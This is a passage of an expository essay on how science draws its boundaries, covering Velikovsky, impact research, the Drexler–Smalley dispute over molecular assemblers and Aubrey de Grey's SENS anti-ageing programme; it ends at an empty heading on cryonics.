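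The hearing took place in February 1974, at the AAAS meeting in San Francisco. Carl Sagan had proposed it, as he had the Boston debate on UFOs, and Velikovsky came to face his critics. Sagan went through the theory claim by claim. He had helped to establish why Venus is hot, and he pointed out that a correct guess does not make a theory correct. The Nation's *From Visionary to the Fringe* describes his critique as the first admission that scientists could not just expect the public to trust their disapproval. The session was not a great success, and according to Palmer even conventional scientists acknowledged flaws in how it was run and reported. Some Velikovskians claimed victory, while others began to revise the theory. Velikovsky died in 1979, and most of his following soon disappeared.

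### From Arizona to Yucatán

Nobody has observed a large asteroid hitting the Earth, so people who study such impacts have had to rely on the traces of earlier ones. In 1950 most geologists thought that very few traces existed. A famous geologist, Grove Karl Gilbert, had decided in the 1890s that a steam explosion had formed even Meteor Crater in Arizona, which is surrounded by fragments of iron meteorite.

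Eugene Shoemaker, a geologist with the United States Geological Survey, compared the Arizona crater with those left by nuclear tests in Nevada, and found that at both the rock layers had folded back over the rim. In 1960 he, Edward Chao and Beth Madsen reported that the Arizona rocks contained coesite, a dense form of silica that forms only at pressures far higher than a steam explosion can produce. Geologists could now look for coesite elsewhere, and within a year Shoemaker and Chao had found it in Germany, at the Ries basin, about 24 kilometres wide.

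Walter Alvarez, another geologist, wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay at Gubbio in Italy had taken to form. The clay was laid down at the end of the Cretaceous period, when the dinosaurs died out. Walter's father Luis, the physicist who had sat on Robertson's UFO panel, suggested measuring the iridium in it. This metal is very rare in the Earth's crust but arrives steadily in dust from space, so more iridium should mean more time. Working with the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, they found far more than steady dust could explain. In 1980 they reported in *Science* that iridium at the boundary rose to about 30 times the background level in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand.

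A nearby exploding star might have supplied the iridium, but it should also have left a form of plutonium that they could not find. They therefore proposed that an asteroid had hit the Earth. They used the amount of iridium in each square centimetre of clay, the area of the Earth and the iridium content of meteorites to estimate that the asteroid was about 10 kilometres wide. The impact would have filled the upper atmosphere with dust, and plants would have died from lack of sunlight.

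Many physicists, chemists and geologists liked the Alvarez hypothesis. Most specialists in fossil vertebrates came to accept the impact, but not that it had killed the dinosaurs, and some scientists blamed enormous volcanic eruptions in India instead. In 1984 another team found quartz grains in the boundary clay with the fine parallel fractures that a violent shock leaves. The crater, about 180 kilometres across, was harder to find because it lies buried under Mexico's Yucatán peninsula, near the village of Chicxulub. Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo, who were looking for oil, had described a huge circular structure there at a conference in 1981, but few people studying the extinction noticed until Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified it as the likely crater in 1991.

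A 2007 commentary in Geoscientist, the magazine of the Geological Society of London, complained that dinosaurs had brought impact research a "funding tsunami" and a part in the film *Armageddon*. If this is right, a popular story helped impact research, which is roughly the opposite of the effect flying saucers had on SETI.

Astronomers then saw a large impact on another planet. In 1993 Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet that Jupiter had torn into more than twenty pieces. Calculations soon showed that the pieces would hit Jupiter in July 1994, and they did, leaving dark marks, some larger than the Earth. After that it was harder to laugh at people who wanted to look for dangerous asteroids. In 1998 NASA undertook to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that goal two or three years late. This was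 the Spaceguard survey, named after a project that Arthur C. Clarke invented for a 1973 novel, as he recalled in Times Higher Education's *The risk of raining stones*. Congress later asked NASA to find 90 per cent of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, but the surveys fell far short.

In September 2022 NASA tested whether it could move an asteroid by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres wide that circled a larger asteroid every 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA had defined success as changing that time by at least 73 seconds. The collision shortened it by about 33 minutes.

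### Why this does not vindicate Velikovsky

Palmer writes that the evidence for catastrophes from space, at least in prehistoric times, is now incontrovertible. This is true, though few geologists would have agreed in 1950. But Velikovsky went further and claimed that Venus and Mars had nearly hit the Earth in the time of Moses and Isaiah. The Chicxulub asteroid had well under a millionth of the mass of Venus, and it hit 66 million years ago, long before written records.

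The two theories also depend on different physics. Astronomers used the theory of gravitation that Velikovsky had called a fallacy to predict the Jupiter impacts more than a year in advance, and engineers used it to steer a spacecraft into a small asteroid about 11 million kilometres away. If he had been right about planetary motion, neither the prediction nor the steering should have worked.

### Whether he delayed the work

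Only weak evidence supports the occasional suggestion that Velikovsky made catastrophes so embarrassing that geologists avoided the subject of impacts for a generation. The suggestion is plausible, since McDonald's interest in UFOs had damaged the credibility of his work on ozone.

Geologists disliked impacts long before 1950. Ursula Marvin, in *Impact, and Its Implications for Geology*, describes a "yawning chasm" between geology and the study of meteorites, and traces it to James Hutton, the eighteenth-century founder of modern geology. Hutton wanted to explain the Earth by slow processes that people can still see at work, whereas an impact is sudden and comes from outside. Gilbert was wrong about Meteor Crater before Velikovsky's book appeared, and Palmer himself says that gradualism had dominated for a hundred years by then.

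Scientists also kept publishing about impacts while Velikovsky was notorious. In 1956 the palaeontologist M. W. de Laubenfels suggested in the *Journal of Paleontology* that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. In 1973, near the height of Velikovsky's fame, the chemist Harold Urey, who had been one of his critics, proposed in *Nature* that collisions with comets had ended several geological periods. Neither paper had much effect, probably because neither identified a layer of rock that geologists could test.

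These examples are not conclusive, because journals don't record the papers people were too frightened to write. To show that Velikovsky delayed the work, a historian would need letters, memoirs or referees' reports showing that someone dropped or rejected an idea because it sounded like his. Until somebody produces them, Hutton's influence and the difficulty of measuring iridium in parts per billion seem enough to explain the delay.

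### The Younger Dryas and Tall el-Hammam

The current dispute is about much more recent impacts. Around 12,800 years ago, as the last ice age was ending, the northern climate turned cold again for more than a thousand years. Geologists call this period the Younger Dryas, and most think it was caused by meltwater from the ice sheets disrupting the currents of the North Atlantic. In 2007 a group of researchers proposed in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that a comet had broken up over North America and helped kill off the mammoths and end the Clovis culture of early American hunters.

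This hypothesis requires no new physics, and its supporters include university geologists and archaeologists. Their best evidence may be a platinum spike that an independent team reported in 2013 from Greenland ice of about the right age, though other scientists have suggested a volcanic source. The main difficulty is that nobody has found a crater of the right age. Supporters answer that the fragments exploded in the air. That is possible, but then the whole case depends on tiny traces in the soil.

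In February 2026 the journal *PLOS One* retracted two papers about such traces by members of the Comet Research Group, which promotes the hypothesis. One reported comet dust in sediment from Baffin Bay. According to Retraction Watch's *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions*, the journal found that some of the supposed dust was the remains of common marine plankton. A co-author had also acknowledged at least 43 incorrect references, which he attributed to AI. The other paper reported shocked quartz at three American sites, but the researchers had not analysed enough sediment above and below the layer to show that the quartz was confined to it. The Alvarez team had avoided this weakness by comparing its 30-fold enrichment with a background level. Christopher Moore, the corresponding author of both papers, stands by the data and calls the problems procedural, which is fair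 for the incorrect references but not for the missing comparison.

Members of the same group had made a more Velikovskian claim in *Scientific Reports* in 2021. They argued that an explosion in the air had destroyed Tall el-Hammam, a Bronze Age city near the Dead Sea, about 3,600 years ago, and might have inspired the story of Sodom. They compared it to the blast that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908. Scott Jaret and R. Scott Harris replied in 2022 that ancient smelting might explain the melted material. Mark Boslough, a physicist who specializes in such explosions, and Ari Bruno argued that the paper had misused its sources on Tunguska. The original authors also had to publish a correction admitting that they had inappropriately altered several dozen images. The journal retracted the paper on 24 April 2025, and The Jerusalem Post reported that the editors were "no longer confident"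 in its conclusions.

Allen West, the paper's corresponding author, told Retraction Watch (*Sodom comet paper to be retracted*, 2025) that a small, vocal group of scientists was trying to stifle discussion, and he promised to republish the work with new data. Velikovsky had said much the same about Shapley, with better reason. Shapley condemned a book he had not read and put pressure on its publisher, whereas West's critics read the paper and published specific objections in the same journal. West's side has one legitimate complaint, that the journal declined to publish a reply by six of the paper's authors. But in that reply they accepted Boslough and Bruno's points and said only that none of them affected the conclusion.

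## Nanoscience and molecular manufacturing

The chemist Richard Smalley said that he had entered nanotechnology because of a book by K. Eric Drexler, but he later became the most vocal scientist trying to keep Drexler's ideas out of the field. Velikovsky's book had no such influence on the astronomers who attacked him. Smalley and Drexler both expected enormous benefits from controlling matter at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre). They disagreed about whether a machine central to Drexler's vision could exist, and they argued about it while Congress was deciding how to support the field.

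### Machines that build with molecules

Drexler published his proposal in a scientific journal in 1981 and for a wide audience in his 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, and the chemist chooses ingredients that will mostly react in the right way. *Engines of Creation* proposed machines called assemblers, which would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded only where the designer wanted. Drexler's best evidence was the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins in living cells, in the order that genes specify. He thought engineers could design new proteins, use them to build machines from tougher materials, and use those machines to build almost anything.

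Drexler also wanted assemblers to copy themselves, because a useful factory would need vast numbers of them. One machine placing a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to make 12 grams of diamond. In Drexler's example, a machine that copies itself every thousand seconds has more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours. He warned that runaway replicators outside the factory might consume the living world, a scenario he called "grey goo".

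Drexler's assemblers were also supposed to cure diseases, replace dirty factories and open up space. In the book's foreword, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky vouched for its technical soundness, but he also praised science-fiction writers as the most successful forecasters of technology, which probably didn't help persuade sceptical chemists. Drexler then took a doctorate at MIT and in 1992 published *Nanosystems*, a technical book that worked out the physics with calculations rather than experiments, since nobody had the tools to build what it described.

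### A word that suited everybody

A Japanese scientist had used the term "nanotechnology" in 1974, but Drexler made it famous, and other researchers soon applied it to their own work. Whole Earth Review (1990) reported two uses of the term that did not require an assembler. The director of a laboratory at Cornell University took it to mean making smaller devices with the methods of the chip industry, while a chemist at MIT thought it described synthetic organic chemistry.

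Nanoscientists benefited from the excitement about molecular manufacturing. A 1999 government brochure called nanotechnology "Shaping the World Atom by Atom" and quoted Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, calling it "the builder's final frontier". The National Nanotechnology Initiative followed in 2000. An article in The New Atlantis (2004), sympathetic to Drexler, claimed that politicians who voted for nanotechnology thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing rather than in products like stain-free trousers. That probably overstates Drexler's influence, since Smalley and others were making large promises about computing and medicine that didn't involve assemblers. But the promise to rebuild the world atom by atom was close to Drexler's, and more exciting than most of the research it helped fund.

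Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, found that enthusiasts claimed both that nanotechnology would profoundly change the world and that it was nothing very new. The first claim helps justify funding, and the second helps reassure people who are worried about safety. Tyndall had similarly described science in more than one way.

### Bill Joy's essay

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species (Joy, 2000). His main concern, according to The Register (2000), was destructive self-replication. He thought these technologies more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction, partly because nobody would need a huge industrial plant to use them. Joy had helped to build the modern computer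 industry, so it was hard to call him an enemy of technology. Two years later Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of predatory nanomachines.

Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* traces much of the public's doubt about the field to grey goo, Drexler's scenario of runaway replicators. Researchers who had welcomed the attention Drexler brought them now had to respond to the fear he had raised. Saying that replicators were a long way off, or that engineers could make them safe, would still have left people something to fear. Scientists who said assemblers were impossible could reject the danger entirely and keep the rest of nanotechnology, but their position required Drexler to be wrong.

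Journalists had already supplied some of this language. In 1996 Gary Stix of *Scientific American* compared Drexler's writing to the scientific romances of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells. *MIT Technology Review* introduced Smalley's own large claims by assuring readers they were not the ravings of a trendy futurist.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), Smalley asked how soon we would see Drexler's robots and answered "never". He had two objections, both of which had appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* in 1997. The first was that the fingers would be too fat. A chemical reaction involves several atoms close together, so a machine that controlled each of them would need many tiny fingers, and these would also be made of atoms and would not fit into the space. The second was that the fingers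 would be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off when the machine tried to release it.

Drexler replied with colleagues that year and with open letters in 2003. That December *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed one of the open letters and three more letters between him and Smalley. Baum (2003) introduced the letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

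Drexler called Smalley's argument about fingers a straw man. He had never proposed gripping individual atoms, only positioning whole reactive molecules. The atoms in such molecules are already held in place by bonds to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers, he argued, and an assembler could too. He also asked for an independent scientific review of the whole idea, and quoted Smalley's remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

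Smalley began his answer by apologising for any offence and saying that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own interest in nanotechnology. He then accepted the comparison with enzymes but based a new objection on it. Enzymes, he said, work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could make wood, flesh and bone, but not steel, a silicon crystal or a laser. If Drexler knew of enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley said, chemists had missed it for centuries, and he wanted to hear about it.

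In his second letter, Drexler said that his factories would be like conventional factories on a desktop, with computers, conveyors and positioning devices. They would contain no enzymes and no roaming swarms of replicators, although their products could include more factories. The machinery would bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or make something else. Engineers could start with molecular machines that worked in liquid and use these to build better ones.

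Smalley complained that Drexler had abandoned their discussion of real chemistry just as it was starting. He wrote that you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together, and that molecules pushed together will usually react in unwanted ways. To control the reaction, he argued, a machine would need something very like an enzyme at the end of its arm. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably without one.

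Drexler had the better of the argument about fingers. *Engines of Creation* described technology as the arranging of atoms, so one can see how Smalley got the picture, but by 2003 he was attacking a design that neither man defended. His claim about water was also too strong. Manufacturers grow silicon crystals without it, and even some biological machinery does not need watery surroundings. Drexler wrote to the magazine in June 2004 that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. (Drexler had co-founded the institute, and few chemists had any reason to join the quarrel.)

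Smalley's suspicion about the short list was a much better objection. Any chemist would try other conditions, as Drexler advised, but only experiments could show how often that would work. Smalley then spoiled the point by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea could not work.

Smalley ended by describing a recent talk he had given to about 700 pupils near Houston, who had been asked to write essays on why they were "nanogeeks". Nearly half of the thirty best essays assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he called on other chemists to help reassure the children.

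Children's fears are not evidence about chemistry. Smalley thought that talk of danger threatened public support for the field, and he asked the readers of a chemists' magazine to unite against the people responsible for such talk. Drexler, by contrast, had seen the danger as a reason for the United States and its allies to develop the technology first, and said that failing to do so would amount to unilateral disarmament.

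### The magazine's part

Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, studied why people came to see these letters as a great scientific controversy. They agree that both men were doing boundary work, but they also look at the editors. They classify *Chemical & Engineering News* as "para-scientific" media, publications closely tied to scientific journals but also written for other readers. They argue that such media turned complicated uncertainties about nanotechnology into two irreconcilable positions, which attracted an audience and influenced policy and research.

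The layout supports them. The magazine billed the letters as a "Point-Counterpoint" on whether assemblers were physically possible, a yes-or-no question. A reader could easily miss that Smalley and Drexler both rejected the idea of fingers that place individual atoms, and that both expected nanotechnology to change the world. But they were already quarreling before the magazine took it up. Smalley had written "never" two years earlier, and Drexler had already published his open letter.

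### What Congress asked for

The U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law two days after the date on that issue, so the letters came too late to affect its wording much. Drexler's supporters had hoped that the law would order a study of molecular manufacturing, the name he now used for his original goal. Instead Congress ordered a one-time study of "molecular self-assembly". In self-assembly, molecules settle into an ordered structure by themselves, as water does when it freezes, whereas Drexler wanted machines to put them in place. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, explained the change by saying that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The Foresight Institute reported the remark in *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* and asked how it fitted with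 a picture of molecular manufacturing on the cover of the chemists' own magazine.

The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) notes that the National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal agencies' work and does not award grants itself, so Drexler had no single office to appeal to. The Initiative did not endorse his programme. This was expulsion in Gieryn's sense, and the new field kept both the funding and the name "nanotechnology".

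### The 2006 review

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the same review, quickly answered Congress's question. Manufacturers already used self-assembly to make materials such as membranes, and simple devices such as medical sensors, so it was clearly feasible for both.

Self-assembly cannot correct errors, which is a basic weakness when the product is complicated. If each part has a one in a thousand chance of going in wrongly, a device with 1,000 parts will come out perfect about 37 per cent of the time, but one with 10,000 parts only about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories avoid this problem by sorting, checking and controlling how the parts move. The committee therefore considered the broader question of whether anyone could build manufacturing systems that made complex things with molecular precision. This was much closer to the review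 Drexler had wanted.

The committee found no fundamental physical barrier to patterning a surface atom by atom, since researchers had already done it, though slowly and with great difficulty. But it said nobody could reliably predict what range of reactions such manufacturing systems could carry out, how often they would make mistakes, how fast they would run or how much energy they would waste. Drexler had calculated answers, but the committee could not say whether his calculations were reliable without experimental demonstrations of the main ideas. It also noted that showing a structure would be stable does not show how to build it.

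This left Smalley's "never" without support, but the committee did not endorse Drexler either. It placed his work outside the mainstream of both science and engineering, perhaps in the tradition of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who analysed space travel by rocket in 1903. The comparison is flattering because Tsiolkovsky turned out to be right, but the committee's other example was the space elevator, which nobody has built. The committee recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to something people could make. In effect, it treated the proposal as an open question with a poor research plan, which seems fairer than anything in the 2003 letters.

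### Whose science fiction?

The literary scholar Colin Milburn argued in a 2002 article and in his 2008 book *Nanovision* that nanoscience was both science and science fiction. He was challenging scientists who called Drexler's work science fiction and assumed that their own was not. He noticed that even sober reports of experiments referred to the "full potential" of nanotechnology, as if the marvellous future were already on its way. He also suggested that Richard Feynman's 1959 talk on building things at very small scales, which Drexler cited as his inspiration, owed something to "Waldo", a 1942 story by Robert Heinlein. If nanoscience depends on imagined futures, rejecting Drexler's work would not rid the field of science fiction.

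A review in a science-fiction magazine, Vector's *Reading List*, accepts Milburn's point that the rhetoric was inflated but does not accept his conclusion. Milburn mostly analysed commentary on the field rather than research papers, and he never analysed a work of fiction in the same way to show that it was similar. A chemist who ends a paper with a hopeful paragraph has still done the experiment that the paper reports.

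López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, compares Drexler's *Engines of Creation* with a collection co-edited by Mihail Roco, who directed the National Nanotechnology Initiative. He finds that both use what critics of science fiction call a novum, an invention from which a whole changed world follows. The device lets an author get from what laboratories can do now to what they may do one day without explaining every step. López doesn't think this makes the science bad, but it does make "science fiction" a poor reason for excluding Drexler, since the people who remained in the field told the same sort of story.

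### Atomic precision in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself, but some narrower techniques have advanced a long way. The 2006 committee described how Australian physicists had used an extremely sharp metal tip to remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface so that they could insert phosphorus atoms at the exposed sites. In 2025 a Sydney group reported an 11-qubit quantum processor made of phosphorus atoms placed in silicon by this kind of method. Biochemists can also design new proteins on computers, which is the first step on Drexler's route, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing so.

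Both sides could cite the silicon work as support. It takes place in a vacuum, where Smalley had doubted that such precise chemistry was possible. But the tip only clears the sites, and the phosphorus compound then reacts with the surface by itself, so the method falls short of a machine that pushes molecules together. It also adds only one entry to Smalley's short list. The committee had estimated that atomic-scale patterning might reach factories in about forty years if manufacturers kept up their pace, and only twenty have passed.

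No one has built an assembler, which counts against anyone who expected one by now. This is weaker evidence that assemblers are impossible, because most nanotechnology funding went to other research and few people have tried to build one.

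## Biology of ageing, life-extension advocates and cryonics

Biologists who study ageing (biogerontologists) hope to find treatments that slow human ageing, but they have to compete with clinics and websites selling remedies that supposedly do so already. Chemists never had this problem with Drexler's assemblers, because nobody could buy one.

Other scientists were long suspicious of the biology of ageing, according to Jennifer Fishman, Robert Binstock and Marcie Lambrix in *Anti-aging science* (2008). It reminded them of charlatans, some thought nobody should meddle with ageing, and much of the research was not very good. Biogerontologists gained standing slowly, helped by the founding of the National Institute on Aging in 1974, advances in genetics, and their own steady efforts to distinguish their science from non-science.

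### The warning of 2002

In *Position Statement on Human Aging* (2002), S. Jay Olshansky, Leonard Hayflick and Bruce Carnes warned the public against useless and possibly harmful anti-ageing products. Another 48 scientists endorsed the statement. Scientific American's *The Truth about Human Aging* introduced the statement and said that scientists had unwittingly helped the sellers by keeping quiet. Their companion essay, *No Truth to the Fountain of Youth* (2002), made the main point that nobody had proved that any remedy on the market worked. Olshansky also presented mock Silver Fleece Awards for anti-ageing quackery, an idea he borrowed from Senator Proxmire.

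The anthropologist Courtney Everts Mykytyn notes that the scientists most resented the claim that treatments already existed. They agreed much less about future treatments. Hayflick (2004), in *"Anti-aging" is an oxymoron*, declared that no intervention will slow, stop or reverse human ageing, but many of his colleagues were looking for one. Binstock's *Anti-aging medicine and research* (2004) drew attention to the awkward fact that the researchers were attacking people whose goal they often shared.

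A year earlier, Binstock (2003), in *The war on "anti-aging medicine"*, had interpreted the campaign as boundary work, largely an attempt to protect hard-won legitimacy and research money. He told HealthDay, in *A Battle for the Ages* (2003), that the scientists were hurting their own cause. He may have been right about the scientists' motives and tactics, but the sellers of anti-aging medicine still had no good evidence for it.

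*Authors and Endorsers* lists Aubrey de Grey of Cambridge University as an endorser. In April 2002 he and Olshansky had signed a letter to *Science*, *Antiaging technology and pseudoscience*. Three years later Olshansky and eight others connected with the position statement signed an attack on de Grey.

### De Grey's plan

De Grey was a computer scientist who had taught himself biology. MIT Technology Review's *Do You Want to Live Forever?* noted in 2005 that he had never done a laboratory experiment in human biology. He called his programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). Senescence is the rise in illness and death rates as people get older.

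He argued that the chemistry of staying alive damages the body, and that the damage eventually makes people ill. Biogerontologists wanted to slow the damage by adjusting that chemistry, which nobody understands well enough. Doctors treat the illnesses, by which time it is too late. De Grey proposed to repair the damage in between, much as a mechanic can keep an old car running without stopping rust from forming. He divided the damage into seven kinds:

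| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Lost cells | Replace them, mainly with stem cells |
| Cancerous cells | Remove the genes that let cells divide indefinitely |
| Harmful cells that no longer divide | Kill them |
| Mutations in mitochondria | Put working copies of the genes in the cell nucleus |
| Waste inside cells | Add enzymes from microbes to digest it |
| Waste between cells | Get the immune system to clear it |
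| Stiffening links between proteins | Break them with drugs |

The repairs would not have to be perfect. If the first treatments gave a 60-year-old another thirty years, researchers could use that time to improve them, and the improved versions might provide still more. De Grey therefore predicted in *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006) that many people already alive might live 1,000 years or more. In *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (2006), he described the aim less startlingly, saying that the seven repairs together would make death from age-related causes about as rare as death from bacterial infection is now. He expected the whole plan to work in mice within ten years and perhaps in people ten years after that.

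### Twenty-eight signatures

In July 2005 de Grey published *Resistance to debate on how to postpone ageing is delaying progress and costing lives* in *EMBO Reports*, telling his colleagues that they would get more public money if they discussed life extension openly. Twenty-eight of them replied in the same journal that November with *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005). They included Robert Butler, the first director of the National Institute on Aging, and several of the best-known researchers in the field. They wrote that the SENS agenda "commands no respect at all" among informed scientists. According to Times Higher Education's *Do you want to live to be 800?*, they thought de Grey was doing their field serious harm.

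Warner and colleagues objected that none of the proposed repairs had ever lengthened the life of any organism. They also argued that a plan with many uncertain parts is much less likely to succeed than any one part. According to the reference website senescence.info, 20 per cent of drugs in clinical trials succeed. If each of the seven repairs had that chance, and the chances were independent, all seven would succeed about once in 78,000 attempts.

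This calculation is unnecessarily pessimistic, because researchers can try more than one drug. With ten independent candidates for each repair, the chance of solving all seven problems rises to about 45 per cent. But the candidates would not be independent if they all rested on the same mistake about biology, and the critics argued that biologists did not yet know enough to rule that out.

In *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*, de Grey (2005) answered that his critics were judging engineering as if it were science. He wrote that Lord Kelvin had called heavier-than-air flying machines impossible, and that nobody had blamed Henry Ford because the separate parts of a car don't move when petrol is poured on them. He also said that some of the work his critics accused him of missing was in his own papers, and that none of the signatories had attended his recent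 conference, though several scientists who had refused to sign had.

The point about car parts is fair. An old body usually has several things that can kill it, so each of the seven partial repairs might do little on its own. But Ford could show a customer the finished car, while de Grey had no long-lived mouse and, for some of the repairs, no evidence that they were possible.

De Grey and Warner had a better exchange than Smalley and Drexler did. They soon debated in person, and Warner invited de Grey to write up his talk. When Warner later published his own critique, de Grey's *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try* (2006) praised its measured tone but rejected its conclusion.

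### The $20,000 challenge

Jason Pontin, the editor of *Technology Review*, had been looking for a biologist who would say publicly what many had told him privately. In July 2005 he offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist working on ageing who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate", according to the life-extension site Fight Aging! (*Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge*). The magazine and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had helped to create, each put up half the money.

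The five judges were Craig Venter, who had sequenced the human genome; the roboticist Rodney Brooks; Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft; Anita Goel, who ran a nanotechnology company; and Vikram Kumar, a pathologist and entrepreneur. Five entries arrived, and three met the terms. De Grey wrote a rebuttal to each, and the challengers replied.

Preston Estep and eight colleagues, three of whom had signed the *EMBO Reports* article, submitted the entry the judges liked best. *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan* listed twenty signs of a pseudoscientific plan to extend life, such as an aggressive timeline, a proposer without relevant training, and dependence on at least one technology that does not exist. Some of these are reasonable warnings, but most anticipatory fields also depend on technology that does not exist, and several of the signs describe the proposer's behaviour more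 than his claims.

Estep and colleagues made a stronger case when they discussed biology. De Grey's plan for cancer would delete several genes from a large share of the body's trillions of cells, including the genes for telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the protective ends of chromosomes and that most cancers need. The best methods then available fell many orders of magnitude short of this, even in a dish. Mice bred without telomerase also got more of some cancers once their chromosome ends had worn down. De Grey said he had always allowed for the side effects, but he had no experiment showing that his remedy would work.

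In July 2006 the judges decided that nobody had won. In a summary printed in MIT Technology Review's *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?*, Myhrvold placed SENS in a "middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas". He would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims were right, but thought that Estep's team had been too quick to call ideas pseudoscientific when they could not show it. Brooks doubted that the team understood engineering. The magazine still gave the team its $10,000, which they passed on to a charity for ageing research. The Methuselah Foundation kept its half. Its director told Live Science, in *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*, that paying the losers was a perversion of the competition.

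*Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006) complained that nobody on the panel had relevant expertise and that the judges had ignored evidence of misrepresentation by de Grey, an accusation all three teams had made independently. The complaint about expertise was fair, and it repeats the quarrel between Combe and the Edinburgh anatomists over who was entitled to judge phrenology. But specialists would also have struggled to award the prize, because the rules required proof that an untried plan did not deserve discussion. The judges' verdict did not settle whether anyone should have funded the plan.

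### Geroscience

Much of de Grey's general aim has since become respectable under the name of geroscience. Its central idea is that the processes of ageing contribute to many chronic diseases, so slowing ageing might delay heart disease, cancer and dementia together. In the early 2010s the National Institute on Aging set up a geroscience group with staff from across the National Institutes of Health. In 2013 Carlos López-Otín and colleagues published a list of nine "hallmarks of aging", later extended to twelve, which many laboratories now use to organise their work.

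The hallmarks overlap with de Grey's seven kinds of damage, as would be expected of two lists drawn from the same literature. Estep's team had already pointed out that other scientists discovered all seven pathologies through ordinary research. De Grey's supporters nevertheless see the overlap as vindication, and *Why SENS makes sense*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives him too much credit by claiming that his plan has been widely accepted and proposed again by others. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025) still treats the two as competing frameworks, with SENS as a programme of repair and the hallmarks as a classification of causes. The predictions of thousand-year lives and the claim that the list of repairs was nearly complete have stayed outside the mainstream.

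Results in mice have partly supported de Grey. In 2016 researchers at the Mayo Clinic killed some of the harmful non-dividing cells in ordinary mice, and the mice lived longer. Warner and colleagues had said that no component of SENS had extended life, and this one now had by itself. But the most reliable life-extending drug in mice is probably rapamycin, which acts on a pathway cells use to detect nutrients. De Grey had little hope for that approach, because he thought copying the effects of famine had already failed as a strategy. In 2009 a government testing programme reported that, among mice given rapamycin from the age of 600 days, the age by which nine in ten had died was 14 per cent higher in females and 9 per cent higher in males. Two of the leading researchers, David Harrison and Richard Miller, had signed the article against SENS. The complete SENS plan was due to be working in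 mice by about 2016, but nobody has achieved that.

The evidence in people is much weaker. The PEARL trial, published in 2025, gave healthy adults low weekly doses of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks, and 114 people finished. The drug did not significantly reduce abdominal fat, the trial's main measure, although women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. UNITY Biotechnology, the best-known company trying to kill the non-dividing cells, first failed with a treatment for arthritic knees. Its eye drug then narrowly missed its main target in 2025, and the company decided to close. Neither PEARL nor the eye drug trial could have shown whether anyone lived longer. A proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin would count new age-related diseases in about 3,000 older people, but it was still short of money ten years after its organisers discussed it with regulators.

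Cellular reprogramming, which was not one of de Grey's seven repairs, has attracted far more money. Altos Labs began work on it in 2022 with $3 billion. The field grew out of Shinya Yamanaka's discovery in 2006 that four genes can return an adult cell to something like its embryonic state. Researchers now try to use such genes briefly, so that an old cell recovers some youthful functions without losing its cell type or turning into a tumour.

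*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) lists reprogramming among the methods that lengthen the remaining lives of old animals. In one study, treated mice aged 124 weeks lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with about nine for untreated mice. This doubled their remaining time but lengthened their whole lives by only about 7 per cent. In January 2026 American regulators allowed Life Biosciences, a Boston company, to begin testing a version with three of the four genes in people with damaged optic nerves. The trial mainly tests safety. If it goes well, patients may see better, but the trial will not show whether reprogramming slows ageing in the rest of the body.

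The prizes have changed too. XPRIZE Healthspan, a $101 million competition, is for a treatment that restores at least ten years' worth of muscle, brain and immune function in older people. In 2025 it divided $10 million among forty teams. De Grey's foundation had offered its prize for long-lived mice, whereas XPRIZE Healthspan measures how well people function after a year of treatment, which is easier to test and defend.

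### Freezing the dead

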